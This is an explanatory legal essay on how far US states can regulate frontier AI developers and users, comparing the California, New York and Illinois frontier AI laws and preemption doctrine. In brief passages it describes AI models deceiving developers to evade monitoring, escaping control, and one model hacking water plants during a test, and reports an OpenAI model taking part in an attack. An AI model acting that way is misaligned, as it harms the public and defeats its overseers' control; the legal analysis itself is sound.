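# Limits of State Jurisdiction over AI Developers and Users, and the Case for Federal Authority over Misuse and Catastrophic Risk

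## How power over AI is divided between the states and the federal government

Both the states and the federal government can regulate artificial intelligence. As of December 2026, Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law, and the only binding US rules aimed at AI's worst dangers were state laws, including two that California and New York enacted in 2025. These laws apply to companies that build frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose AI models. Legislators usually define these as models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The companies sell access to their models across the country and abroad, but a state has less legal power outside its borders. What a state can do about an AI company, or about a person who uses its product to cause harm, therefore depends on constitutional law that is mostly much older than AI.

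### Police power and the powers of Congress

States have a general authority to pass laws for the health, safety and welfare of their people, and they do not need a clause in the Constitution that permits them to act. Lawyers call this authority the police power, and the Center for the Study of Federalism's *Police Power* (2006) describes it as inherent in state government. Zoning rules, medical licences, quarantines and most criminal law rest on it. In *NFIB v. Sebelius*, its 2012 decision on federal health insurance law, the U.S. Supreme Court explained that the Constitution restricts state governments in various ways but "is not the source of their power".

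Congress, by contrast, has only the powers that the Constitution lists. The Tenth Amendment reserves the rest to the states or the people (Constitution Annotated, *Tenth Amendment*, 2012). But the listed powers are extensive, and include taxing and spending, providing for the common defense, and regulating commerce with foreign nations and among the states. The commerce power has grown especially broad. In *United States v. Darby* (1941), excerpted in Justia's *Federal Police Power*, a unanimous Supreme Court called that power "complete in itself" and dismissed the Tenth Amendment as "but a truism". A company that sells access to one AI model to customers in every state is engaged in interstate commerce on any reading, so Congress almost certainly has the power to regulate it.

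Congress's power to regulate a business does not by itself stop the states from regulating it too, and most American companies are subject to both state and federal rules. But the states' police power has limits even where Congress has not acted. In *Artificial Intelligence in the United States* (2026), an essay from the free-market Foundation for Economic Education, Kevin Frazier and Antoine Langrée describe an upper bound set by the authority the Constitution gives the federal government and a lower bound set by individual rights. Their example of a proper state law is quarantine, which applies to people in or entering one place and directly reduces a danger to its residents. They think California's and New York's frontier AI laws fit this pattern badly, because those laws regulate laboratories before anyone deploys a model in the state and because the benefit to the state's own residents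 is diffuse.

The objection about diffuse benefits looks weak. Building codes and food-safety laws also protect the public at large, and no one doubts that states may pass them. The geographical objection is stronger. Courts infer from Congress's commerce power that states may not unduly burden interstate trade, even when Congress has passed no law on the subject. This doctrine is called the dormant Commerce Clause, and how strictly it limits state AI laws is disputed.

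### Supremacy and preemption

The Supremacy Clause of the Constitution makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land", so valid federal law overrides state law that conflicts with it. Lawyers call this preemption. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a primer for members of Congress, divides preemption into two main types. Express preemption occurs when a federal statute or regulation explicitly displaces state law. Implied preemption occurs when a court concludes from the structure and purpose of a federal law that Congress meant to displace state law, even though the text does not say so.

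Implied preemption can cover a whole field. The Supreme Court has held that federal law occupies the fields of nuclear safety and locomotive equipment, so states may not add their own rules there. Implied preemption can also arise from a particular conflict. If a federal law required AI developers to publish certain test results and a state law forbade publication, no company could obey both, and the state law would give way. A state law also gives way if it is an obstacle to what Congress was trying to achieve, for example by setting stricter requirements than a federal standard that Congress intended as a maximum.

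Congress can decide how much state law to displace. It can set a ceiling, so that no state may demand more than the federal rule, or a floor, which displaces weaker state rules but leaves more protective ones in place. It can also add a savings clause, which shields some category of state law. Courts treat Congress's purpose as decisive, but how they determine it is not always predictable. At times the Supreme Court has presumed that Congress did not mean to override the states' police powers unless it made that purpose clear. As Adkins and colleagues show, the Court has applied this presumption inconsistently, and since a 2016 decision lower courts have disagreed about whether it still applies when a statute has an express preemption clause. The exact wording of any AI preemption clause would therefore matter a great deal.

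Preemption also needs a source in federal law, and a president's policy preference is not enough. The executive order on state AI laws that President Trump signed in December 2025 did not repeal any of them. It set up a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports the objections of Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center. His argument that a president cannot eliminate state laws by order is well founded. His parallel claim about the Federal Trade Commission, which has proposed to treat some state AI rules as impliedly preempted, is more debatable, because a federal regulation can preempt state law when Congress has given the agency the power to issue it.

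### Three kinds of jurisdiction

The word "jurisdiction" covers several different powers, and much confusion about state AI laws comes from treating them as one. The American Society of International Law's *Jurisdictional, Preliminary, and Procedural Concerns* (2014), a chapter in a handbook for judges, takes its definitions from a standard summary of American foreign relations law:

- *Jurisdiction to prescribe* is the power to make rules for a person or an act.
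- *Jurisdiction to adjudicate* is the power of a court to hear a case against a particular defendant. Over persons, American lawyers call it personal jurisdiction.
- *Jurisdiction to enforce* is the power to compel compliance or punish disobedience, by subpoena, search, arrest or collection of a penalty.

A traffic accident shows the difference between a state's powers to prescribe law, adjudicate claims and enforce the outcome. Suppose a man who lives in Vermont drives into New Hampshire, runs a red light, hits a parked car and goes home. New Hampshire's traffic law governs what he did, and its courts can hear the car owner's claim because the crash happened there. But New Hampshire's police cannot arrest him in Vermont, and its sheriffs cannot seize his Vermont bank account. New Hampshire needs Vermont's help to enforce its law or a court judgment against him there.

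Vermont had no power to set the rules at a New Hampshire traffic light, but its courts can hear a claim against the man because he lives there, and its officers can collect the money. If he also owns a cabin in Maine, and he loses in New Hampshire and does not pay, the car's owner can take the judgment to Maine and have the cabin sold. Maine would then be enforcing the judgment, although it did not make the rule and its courts may have had no power to hear the original dispute.

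Countries, like American states, have separate powers to make rules and to enforce them. The American Society of International Law notes that the United States may enforce a foreign judgment against property on American soil even if no American court could have heard the case. It may not seize property abroad to satisfy an American judgment, even if American law applied and an American court had power over everyone involved. Enforcement is mainly territorial, but the power to make rules reaches further. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States* recognizes a country's power to make rules for conduct on its territory, for its own nationals anywhere, and for conduct elsewhere that has a substantial effect at home. That list is written for countries, and the Constitution places further limits on American states.

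### Developers, users and the harms at issue

A developer is the company that trains a model. A deployer, such as a software firm that builds a legal research tool on someone else's model, offers the model to others in a product. A user gives the system tasks. One company can be both developer and deployer, as when it runs a chatbot on its own model.

Most frontier AI laws impose duties on developers. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), found that the California and New York laws cover only developers, whereas an earlier California bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would also have covered companies that rent out computing power. Users are still subject to other laws, and *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) points out that many harmful uses of AI, such as identity fraud,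 are already crimes. It proposes regulating the large companies at the frontier, because fixed technical thresholds for models go out of date and rules for every use burden the people who adopt the technology.

Misuse is a person's deliberate use of an AI system to cause serious harm, such as through a cyberattack or work on a weapon. Loss of control occurs when a model acts in ways its developer did not intend and cannot reliably stop, possibly without anyone intending harm. All the state bills that CSIS compared cover cyberattacks and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and most also cover loss of control.

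The usual legal term for the worst outcomes of either kind is catastrophic risk. California's definition, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces, requires a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's activities with a frontier model will "materially contribute" to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The leading federal bill uses the same two figures, according to PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act*. Wording and thresholds vary elsewhere; CSIS found casualty figures between 50 and 100. The phrase "materially contribute" covers disasters that a person plans and a model only assists. The thresholds exclude nearly all everyday misuse, including most fraud and most fake images, however badly it hurts its victims.

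### An example case

Suppose a man in Ohio decides to attack water-treatment plants in Texas. He opens an account with a developer in California and uses its model to look for weaknesses in the software that runs the plants. The model refuses some of his requests, so he sends those to a second model, whose developer has its staff and computers in a foreign country and no office in the United States. An accomplice abroad helps him combine what the two models produced and launches the attack from there. The contaminated water seriously injures sixty people in Texas.

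The first developer is in California, as are the employees who run its monitoring and, we assume, its records of the account. The user and his computer are in Ohio. The victims are in Texas, which therefore has the strongest reason to act. The accomplice and the foreign developer are outside all three states, and neither American company records nor Ohio's search warrants would reveal everything the user asked the second model to do.

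Texas can make the Ohio man's conduct a crime, but it needs Ohio's cooperation to bring him to trial. In *Strassheim v. Daily* (1911), an interstate extradition case, Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that a state may punish someone who acts elsewhere to cause harm within it "as if he had been present at the effect", provided the state first gets him within its power. Federal officers can search and arrest in all three states, but they need consent to do so in a foreign country.

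If the California model instead breaks into the plants by itself during an internal test, there is no user in Ohio and no accomplice, and one company in one state holds most of the evidence. Distance is then a much smaller obstacle to state regulation, at least for the developer's state, so arguments about misuse do not automatically apply to loss of control.

The original case raises three questions about state power:

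- Can a state bind a developer outside its borders? Texas might want to require the California company to test its models for this kind of danger.
- Can a state govern use outside its borders? California can regulate a company in California, but it does not follow that California can decide what a customer in Ohio may do with the product.
- Can a state act abroad? Someone has to obtain the foreign developer's records and find the accomplice, probably with the help of another government.

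### Three claims about federal law

Arguments for federal regulation often cite weak points in state power, and they tend to conflate three claims: that the country needs a federal law, that no state rules should exist alongside it, and that states should stop regulating now, before any federal law exists.

The need for a federal law is the least controversial point. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports support in both parties for binding rules on frontier developers. Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) describes a Washington panel on December 1, 2026, at which a state lawmaker, a technology lobbyist and a privacy advocate all favoured more oversight of AI but disagreed about who should hold the authority. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, wanted the federal government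 to handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines but opposed broad preemption. Butler, the privacy advocate, wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections. Matt Schruers, who leads a trade association for technology companies, argued for one standard in all fifty states.

In November 2025, Trump demanded exclusive federal regulation of AI, writing that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (quoted in Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). The FRONTIER Act, the leading House bill, would originally have barred states from imposing new obligations on developers, but only in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, released an outline in November 2026 that replaced this ban with a federal minimum that states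 could exceed. She still supported a federal law but had changed her position on making it exclusive.

Utah offers the clearest example of the demand that states stop now. In February 2026 the White House told the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to Fiefia's frontier AI bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), and the bill died in the senate. There was no federal statute to take its place. CSIS recommends nearly the opposite, which is to let state laws develop and use the lessons from them to write a national law. A person could accept that advice and still want the national law to be exclusive once Congress passes it.

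The example case supports the first of the three claims more than the other two. If no state can reach the accomplice or the foreign developer, that is a reason to want federal action. It is not a reason to strike down a California rule for the developer in California, unless that rule causes harm that a federal rule would avoid. Justifying a halt to state regulation today would require showing that the states' rules are worse than having no rules while Congress deliberates.

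## What state frontier AI laws require and whom they claim to cover

Three states have passed laws aimed at catastrophic risk from frontier models. California was the first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025), or SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and then, in March 2026, signed amendments that replaced its text. The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois enacted SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The law also takes effect in January 2027, but some of its heaviest duties start a year later.

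New York and Illinois legislators took most of their definitions from California's law, often word for word, so the three laws cover nearly the same companies and dangers. They differ more in their deadlines, audit requirements and territorial provisions.

### Which companies and which dangers

All three laws use the usual threshold of 10^26 operations for a frontier model, counting fine-tuning as well as the original training run. A company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts training a frontier model.

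The heaviest duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", one that together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Revenue from anywhere in the world counts. The main penalty clauses also cover only large developers. A start-up that trains a frontier model but earns little must still publish basic facts about it and report serious incidents, though it does not face those fines.

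The shared definition of catastrophic risk has a part that is easy to overlook. Besides the thresholds for casualties and damage, it requires a single incident in which a frontier model does at least one of these things:

- It gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed them, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".
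- It evades the control of its developer or user.

This definition covers a person who uses a model to help build a biological weapon, but may not cover one who uses it to help with hacking. In the example of the Ohio man and the Texas water plants, the attack seriously injures sixty people, enough to pass the threshold. But people chose the targets, combined the models' answers and launched the attack. On a plain reading, the models did not carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, so the attack falls outside the definition.

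A state's lawyers could reply that poisoned water is a chemical weapon, or that a model did most of the work unsupervised. None of the laws defines "meaningful" human oversight, which will be hard to judge for AI agents that work for hours between human checks. The laws also exclude risks from information publicly available in much the same form, from lawful federal activity, and from combinations of a frontier model with other software in which the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

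### What developers must publish and report

Each law mainly requires large developers to publish a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer decides whether a model poses a catastrophic risk, what it does to reduce that risk, how it protects the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft, and how it responds to serious incidents. The framework must also cover risks from models that the developer uses only internally.

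Each company sets its own risk thresholds, because none of the laws specifies an acceptable level of risk. A company violates the law if it doesn't follow the framework it has published, but it can change that framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model. A small developer's report covers items such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and explain how far outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the state summaries of risks from internal use, every three months by default. The laws forbid materially false statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

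The main differences are these:

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Compute threshold | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Revenue threshold for large developers | More than $500 million a year | Same | Same |
| Catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, through one of three kinds of model conduct | Same | Same |
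| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes, "in detail" | Yes, from 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has reason to believe, that an incident occurred | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe that an incident occurred |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
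| Independent audit | Optional | Optional | Annual, from 2028 |
| Registration with the state | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Same as New York |
| Who can sue for it | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Stated link to the state | None | Model developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | Stated only for registration |

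Of the three states, only Illinois requires an independent audit (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). According to CSIS, California legislators added an outside review requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before final passage, and New York legislators dropped a similar requirement after fierce opposition.

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor mainly checks whether the company has complied with the act's publication duties and with its own framework. A company with a weak framework could therefore pass if it followed that framework. The auditor must also see unredacted versions of the company's published documents and assess its internal controls. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result. The company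 must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

Newsom signed two more California bills on the subject in September 2026. Senator Jerry McNerney's office describes SB 813, which he wrote, as a voluntary framework for independent organizations that assess AI systems. The state must certify such organizations by January 1, 2028, according to the office's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. AB 1405 requires California to set up a public registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, according to the CalMatters bill summary. Neither measure appears to require frontier developers to undergo audits. Both could still help developers comply with Illinois law, because Illinois's audit requirement begins on January 1, 2028, the deadline for California to certify its first organizations.

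Such work can require a lot of help from the company under review. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated an attack on the AI company Hugging Face in which an OpenAI model took part. According to McNerney's office, the inquiry used about $400,000 in computing credits that OpenAI provided for free. Illinois allows a developer to pay its auditor, so the audits' independence will depend on how strictly the state enforces its rules on financial interests.

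### Where each law applies

SB 53 contains no territorial limit. It covers any "person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model", and sets no condition on where that person is, where the training happened or who uses the model. The closest it comes to a geographical test is a rule on which California county's court can hear a whistleblower's request for an emergency order.

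Read literally, SB 53 would apply to a Texas company that trained a model in Texas and never offered it to a Californian. A court would probably read it more narrowly, because American courts often presume that a legislature means its laws to apply only within its own territory. But the text doesn't specify what connection with California is enough for the law to apply.

California's legislators have written clearer tests for who is covered in other AI laws. SB 53's opening summary describes an existing law on training data that applies when a developer makes a generative AI system "publicly available to Californians for use". SB 942, a 2024 California law on identifying AI-generated content, covers systems that have more than a million monthly users and are publicly accessible in the state. A company could avoid both laws by keeping Californians off its service, but it is much less clear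 that a developer could avoid SB 53 this way.

New York's legislators did include a territorial clause. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* applies only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State". Any one of those connections is enough:

- *Developed* would cover a model if part of the team building it worked in Manhattan.
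- *Deployed* means made available to a third party, so it presumably covers selling access to a customer in New York, even if the computers are elsewhere.
- *Operating* has no definition. It could refer to computers that run the model in New York, to a model that responds to users there, or to both.

Coverage does not depend on where a company has its headquarters. Large developers must give New York the address of their principal place of business and, separately, the address of each office they have in the state, so legislators evidently expected companies based elsewhere to register.

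The New York RAISE Act's clause on activities within the state limits which models the act covers, but does not limit the act to events in New York. If one bank in New York uses a model, the developer must report a critical safety incident involving that model even if the incident happens in Ohio or Japan. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026) makes the law sound narrower than it is by describing it as limited to activities within the state, in contrast to a California law that may apply extraterritorially.

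Suppose a company trains a frontier model in Washington state and sells access to it nationwide. Both New York's law and the literal wording of SB 53 cover the model. If the company instead lets only its own staff in Washington use the model, SB 53's wording still covers it but New York's law does not. New York's clause therefore matters mainly for unreleased models. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* suggests that the clause could also help the act survive a dormant Commerce Clause challenge.

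Illinois's law falls between the other two because it expressly ties only registration to activity in the state. From January 2027, a large developer must file a disclosure statement and pay a fee before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model wholly or partly in Illinois. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, as in New York. The framework, audit and incident-reporting requirements don't include the condition about activity in Illinois. A court could conclude that legislators meant it to apply throughout, or that they wanted it only for registration, since they included it only there.

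None of the three definitions of catastrophic risk depends on where the victims are. If an incident meets the rest of the definition, sixty people injured in Texas count the same as sixty injured in Chicago.

### Suspicious users

Each law requires developers to report a "critical safety incident", and all three use the same four categories:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results.
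- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A model deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Tests designed to bring out this behaviour do not count.

No category of reportable incident covers a suspicious user who has not yet caused harm. The only category that does not require actual harm is deception by a model, which concerns the model's conduct rather than a customer's. Even the theft of a frontier model's weights is not by itself reportable unless someone is hurt.

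The 24-hour deadline does not fill this gap. It applies only when there is already a critical safety incident and the developer discovers that it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The developer can then notify any appropriate authority with jurisdiction, even one outside the state that passed the law.

In the example case, the California developer's staff might notice that a man in Ohio keeps asking about weaknesses in water-treatment software. They could close his account or call the FBI, but none of these three laws requires either. If hacking directed by people falls outside the definition of catastrophic risk, the developer may have no duty to report even after the attack.

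The laws can affect misuse detection indirectly. If a large developer's framework promises to screen accounts for work on weapons and alert the police when it finds any, the state can seek a penalty when the developer breaks that promise. But no law requires the promise, and the company could later remove it. California and Illinois also protect employees responsible for these risks who report a specific and substantial danger from the developer's activities, even before any harm occurs. These protections do not require employees to report.

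New York's new office can also add reporting requirements by rule if it decides they would improve safety and transparency. The act's examples include reporting information after an incident and sending frameworks to the office. It is uncertain whether this power is broad enough for a rule on suspicious users.

### Accepting federal rules in place of state ones

SB 53 lets a developer satisfy California's incident-reporting rules by following federal ones. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to California's and whose purpose is to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk. A developer that tells the office it intends to follow the designated federal standard complies with California's reporting rules if it meets that standard and violates state law if it does not.

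The federal standard does not have to require any report to California, so the state could give up its own reports and still sue a large developer that failed to make the federal ones. The offer covers only these reports, and the duties to publish a framework and a transparency report would remain. The offer is optional for the state, and the office must withdraw a designation if the federal standard no longer qualifies. Under preemption, by contrast, Congress decides whether state law gives way.

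New York's version is similar, but developers that use it must send the state copies of their federal reports at the same time. In Illinois, compliance with a designated federal standard can satisfy the whole act, but only if the standard also requires independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's own. A federal law that required incident reports but no audits could therefore replace California's reporting rules, but complying with it would not satisfy the Illinois act.

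These clauses suggest that legislators expected, or at least hoped, that Congress would act. When Pritzker signed the Illinois bill, he said that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation", the Daily Herald reported. He was arguing for federal law, but not for an end to state law in the meantime. Both states also limit what their local governments can regulate. California's SB 53 overrides city and county rules adopted since the start of 2025 on catastrophic risk from frontier developers, and Illinois reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state.

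### Compliance by developers in other states

The effect of the New York and Illinois laws depends almost entirely on whether companies based elsewhere comply, since OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all based in California. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states' laws have in effect created a national compliance standard, because developers will offer their models nationwide, including in these states. This is plausible, since a company that sells everywhere would have to give up three large markets to avoid all three laws. But it is a law firm's judgement about incentives and does not show that any particular company has complied.

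The strongest evidence will not be available until 2027. New York's and Illinois's laws do not take effect until January 2027, so developers have not yet had to comply with most of their requirements. California must publish its first annual summary of critical safety incidents by January 1, 2027, but the figures will be anonymous and aggregated, so they may not show whether any out-of-state company filed a report.

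A published safety framework is weak evidence that a company accepts a state's authority. When California's legislators passed SB 53, they found that the major developers had already adopted such frameworks voluntarily. A company in Washington state may have published its framework in response to California law, or it may have published one anyway.

Registration should be more informative, because New York and Illinois must each publish a list of the large developers that have filed disclosure statements. An out-of-state company on New York's list will have accepted at least the duty to register there. A large developer that sells to New Yorkers without registering will risk a penalty of $1,000 a day, if New York can collect it.

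## Whether a state can set rules for developers in other states

A developer in Washington state that does not want to register in New York could argue that New York lacks the power to regulate it. American courts recognize a rule against extraterritorial legislation, which bars a state from making law for conduct that takes place entirely outside its borders. The rule limits a state's jurisdiction to prescribe, which is a separate question from whether New York's courts could hear a case against the company or collect a penalty from it.

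New York plainly cannot set the speed limit in Seattle. Disputes arise when a state regulates something within its borders, such as a sale, and the rule changes what a company does elsewhere. State AI laws almost unavoidably have this effect, because a developer may train a model in one state, test it in another and sell access to it everywhere.

### Where the rule comes from

No clause of the Constitution contains this rule, and lawyers disagree about its source. Many point to the dormant Commerce Clause, arguing that because the Constitution puts Congress in charge of trade among the states, one state cannot regulate trade that happens in another.

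Others rely on the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of due process, which requires a real connection between a state and the events it regulates. In *Home Insurance Co. v. Dick* (1930), the Supreme Court held that Texas courts could not apply a Texas statute to a boat insurance policy made in Mexico for use in Mexican waters, even though the claimant's permanent home was in Texas.

Another argument rests on the equality of the states. If Indiana could write the rules for factories in Ohio, Ohioans would live under laws made by a legislature they do not elect, and Ohio would have less control over its own territory than Indiana has over its own.

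The constitutional source of a limit on states matters because it determines whether Congress can lift that limit. Congress can let states pass laws that the dormant Commerce Clause would otherwise forbid, since the commerce power belongs to Congress, but it cannot let them violate due process. Some lawyers also cite the Privileges and Immunities Clause, which protects citizens of one state when they deal with another. An AI company would gain little from it, because the Supreme Court does not treat corporations as citizens under this clause.

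Kevin Frazier, in The Regulatory Review's *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy* (2025), concedes that these principles are muddled but argues that courts must still enforce them. He considers the ban on extraterritorial state laws as much a part of the Constitution as the limits on the federal government's power to command state governments. He is right that an unclear rule can still be binding. But if judges disagree about the rule's source, they will also disagree about its scope, which is the issue in most disputes over state AI laws.

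### From milk prices to beer prices

The Supreme Court developed the commerce version of the rule mainly in cases about prices. In the 1930s New York guaranteed its dairy farmers a minimum price for milk, and it barred milk from other states unless their farmers had received the same minimum. In *Baldwin v. G.A.F. Seelig* (1935), the Court refused to enforce the ban because New York could not project its legislation into another state by regulating the price that buyers paid there.

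*Edgar v. MITE Corp.* (1982) concerned an Illinois corporate takeover law that could apply to an offer for a company's shares even when neither the buyer nor any of the shareholders had a connection to Illinois. A plurality of the justices, meaning the largest group that agreed on the reasoning but less than a majority, concluded that Illinois could not directly regulate transactions that took place entirely outside the state.

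The broadest language came in *Healy v. Beer Institute* (1989). Connecticut required out-of-state beer suppliers to affirm that their Connecticut prices were no higher than their prices in neighbouring states. A brewer that wanted to offer a discount in Massachusetts therefore had to consider its Connecticut price. The Court struck the law down and criticized it for having the "practical effect" of controlling commerce outside the state. It also worried that every neighbouring state could pass the same law.

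Almost any important state law has practical effects in other states. If *Healy* had meant what it appeared to say, a company could have challenged a state law merely by showing that the law forced it to change its national business. That would have been a strong argument against the frontier AI laws, since most large developers are in California and would have to change their practices there to comply with New York or Illinois law.

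### What the Supreme Court rejected in the pork case

The Court considered this argument in a challenge to California's Proposition 12. The law, which voters approved in 2018, bans the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers lived in stalls too small to turn around in. California imports almost all of its pork, so most of the cost falls on producers in other states. Two farm groups sued, and estimated that compliance would raise costs at the farm by 9.2%. They conceded that California treated its own farmers the same way, but argued that the older cases had created an "almost per se" rule, under which state laws that control commerce elsewhere in practice are almost automatically invalid.

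The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that rule in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for five justices on this point, read the older price cases as decisions about protectionism. The milk and beer laws were invalid because they deliberately took away price advantages that out-of-state sellers would otherwise have had. He also pointed out that state income taxes, environmental rules, libel laws and securities laws all change what people do in other states, so a rule against such effects would put all of them in doubt. Chief Justice John Roberts and three other justices dissented in part, but according to the Federalist Society's summary, their disagreement was over how heavily Proposition 12 burdened trade, which falls under a different legal test.

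The Court therefore rejected a specific rule, under which a state law that does not discriminate against outsiders is still automatically, or almost automatically, invalid if it controls commerce in other states in practice. The Court did not hold that states may regulate whatever they like outside their borders.

Gorsuch wrote that he did not mean to trivialize territory and state boundaries. He said, for example, that a state cannot exempt securities from taxation in another state, or prosecute another state's citizen for acts elsewhere that were not meant to cause harm within its borders and did not. He wrote that the Court has settled such disputes by looking to the Constitution's history and structure, due process, and the clause that requires states to give "full faith and credit" to one another's laws and judgments. He called the division of authority among the states the "horizontal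 separation of powers".

In a footnote on *Edgar*, Gorsuch described the Illinois takeover law as one that "directly regulated out-of-state transactions by those with no connection to the State", and noted that some scholars think the case was really about the horizontal separation of powers. He wrote that the case did not help the pork producers under either reading, because Proposition 12 covers only pork that companies choose to sell in California.

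The footnote describes a law that meets two conditions: it directly regulates a transaction outside the state, and the people involved have no connection with the state. The Court did not say whether a challenger must show both. It also did not say clearly that such a law is unconstitutional, or which clause it would violate. The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, raised these objections and asked which provision of the Constitution contains a horizontal separation of powers. Justice Brett Kavanaugh suggested several in his separate opinion, including the Full Faith and Credit Clause.

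Scholars have disagreed about how much of the old rule survives. The subtitle of Brannon Denning's review, *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), begins "Extraterritoriality Is Dead". Bradley Joondeph is more cautious in *The "Horizontal Separation of Powers" After National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2024). He treats as an open question whether a state can set out to change private behaviour elsewhere because it finds that behaviour morally abhorrent, a question that disputes over abortion have made urgent. Both views can be partly right, because the broad commerce rule is gone, at least outside price regulation, but a narrower rule about direct regulation seems to survive on other grounds.

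Jeffrey Schmitt, a law professor at the University of Dayton, thinks the Court gave up too much. He worries about "indirect extraterritorial legislation", in which a state formally regulates only local conduct but uses the size of its market to change behaviour elsewhere. Frontier AI laws would fit that description. The concern is serious for a company that cannot give up its California customers, but Gorsuch answered that Congress can override the state law if the country needs one rule. So far, Schmitt's objection supports Congress using that power but gives a judge little basis for striking down a sale condition.

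### Out-of-state factories and drug prices

Two appeals court decisions show how a state can still go too far. In the earlier one, *Legato Vapors, LLC v. Cook* (2017), the Seventh Circuit considered an Indiana law on e-cigarette liquid. The law set requirements for the sinks and cleaning products in manufacturers' plants, their contracts with security firms, and the qualifications of those firms' staff. These requirements applied to plants in other states, and the court held that they violated the dormant Commerce Clause. It found no appellate decision that allowed comparable control of out-of-state factories, according to passages quoted in *IN's Vapor Pens and E-Liquid Act Violates the Commerce Clause*, on the law blog Gravel2Gavel.

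Indiana could still protect its residents by imposing reasonable requirements on vaping products sold in the state, according to the Illinois State Bar Association's summary of the ruling. For example, it could limit contaminants in the liquid without specifying which sink the manufacturer had to buy.

*Legato* is hard to reconcile with the pork case, because Proposition 12 also concerns conditions at the place of production, including whether an animal can turn around. A court could distinguish the two because California banned a sale while Indiana told manufacturers how to run their plants. But Indiana's rules also determined who could sell there, so the difference may be largely one of drafting. Protectionism would better explain the result in *Legato*. Courthouse News reported that Indiana's law had reduced the number of companies that could lawfully sell in the state from more than 100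 to six, four of them based there.

The decision still matters for AI because the Seventh Circuit also covers Illinois. Unless that court or the Supreme Court settles the question first, a federal judge in Chicago who hears a challenge to the Illinois frontier law will have to decide how much of *Legato* is still good law.

The later case, decided after *Ross*, concerned a Minnesota law that prohibited manufacturers of generic drugs from imposing excessive price increases on drugs that eventually reached Minnesota consumers. The manufacturers sold to national wholesalers. None of the manufacturers in the association that sued was a Minnesota company, and neither were the three largest wholesalers. Minnesota conceded that it could penalize a Colorado manufacturer for the price it charged a New Jersey distributor if the drugs ended up in Minnesota.

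The Eighth Circuit, in *Ass'n for Accessible Medicines v. Keith Ellison, Atty. General* (2025), ruled that the law was probably unconstitutional and kept it on hold. It read *Ross* as preserving the old rule against controlling prices in other states, and held that a challenger does not have to prove discrimination when a state controls the price of a sale made entirely outside its borders. The court refused to rehear the case in August 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Denies Rehearing of Minnesota Drug Price Law Pause* (2025). The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ended the lawsuit that November with a final judgment both sides had agreed to, in *Association for Accessible Medicines v. Ellison* (2025).

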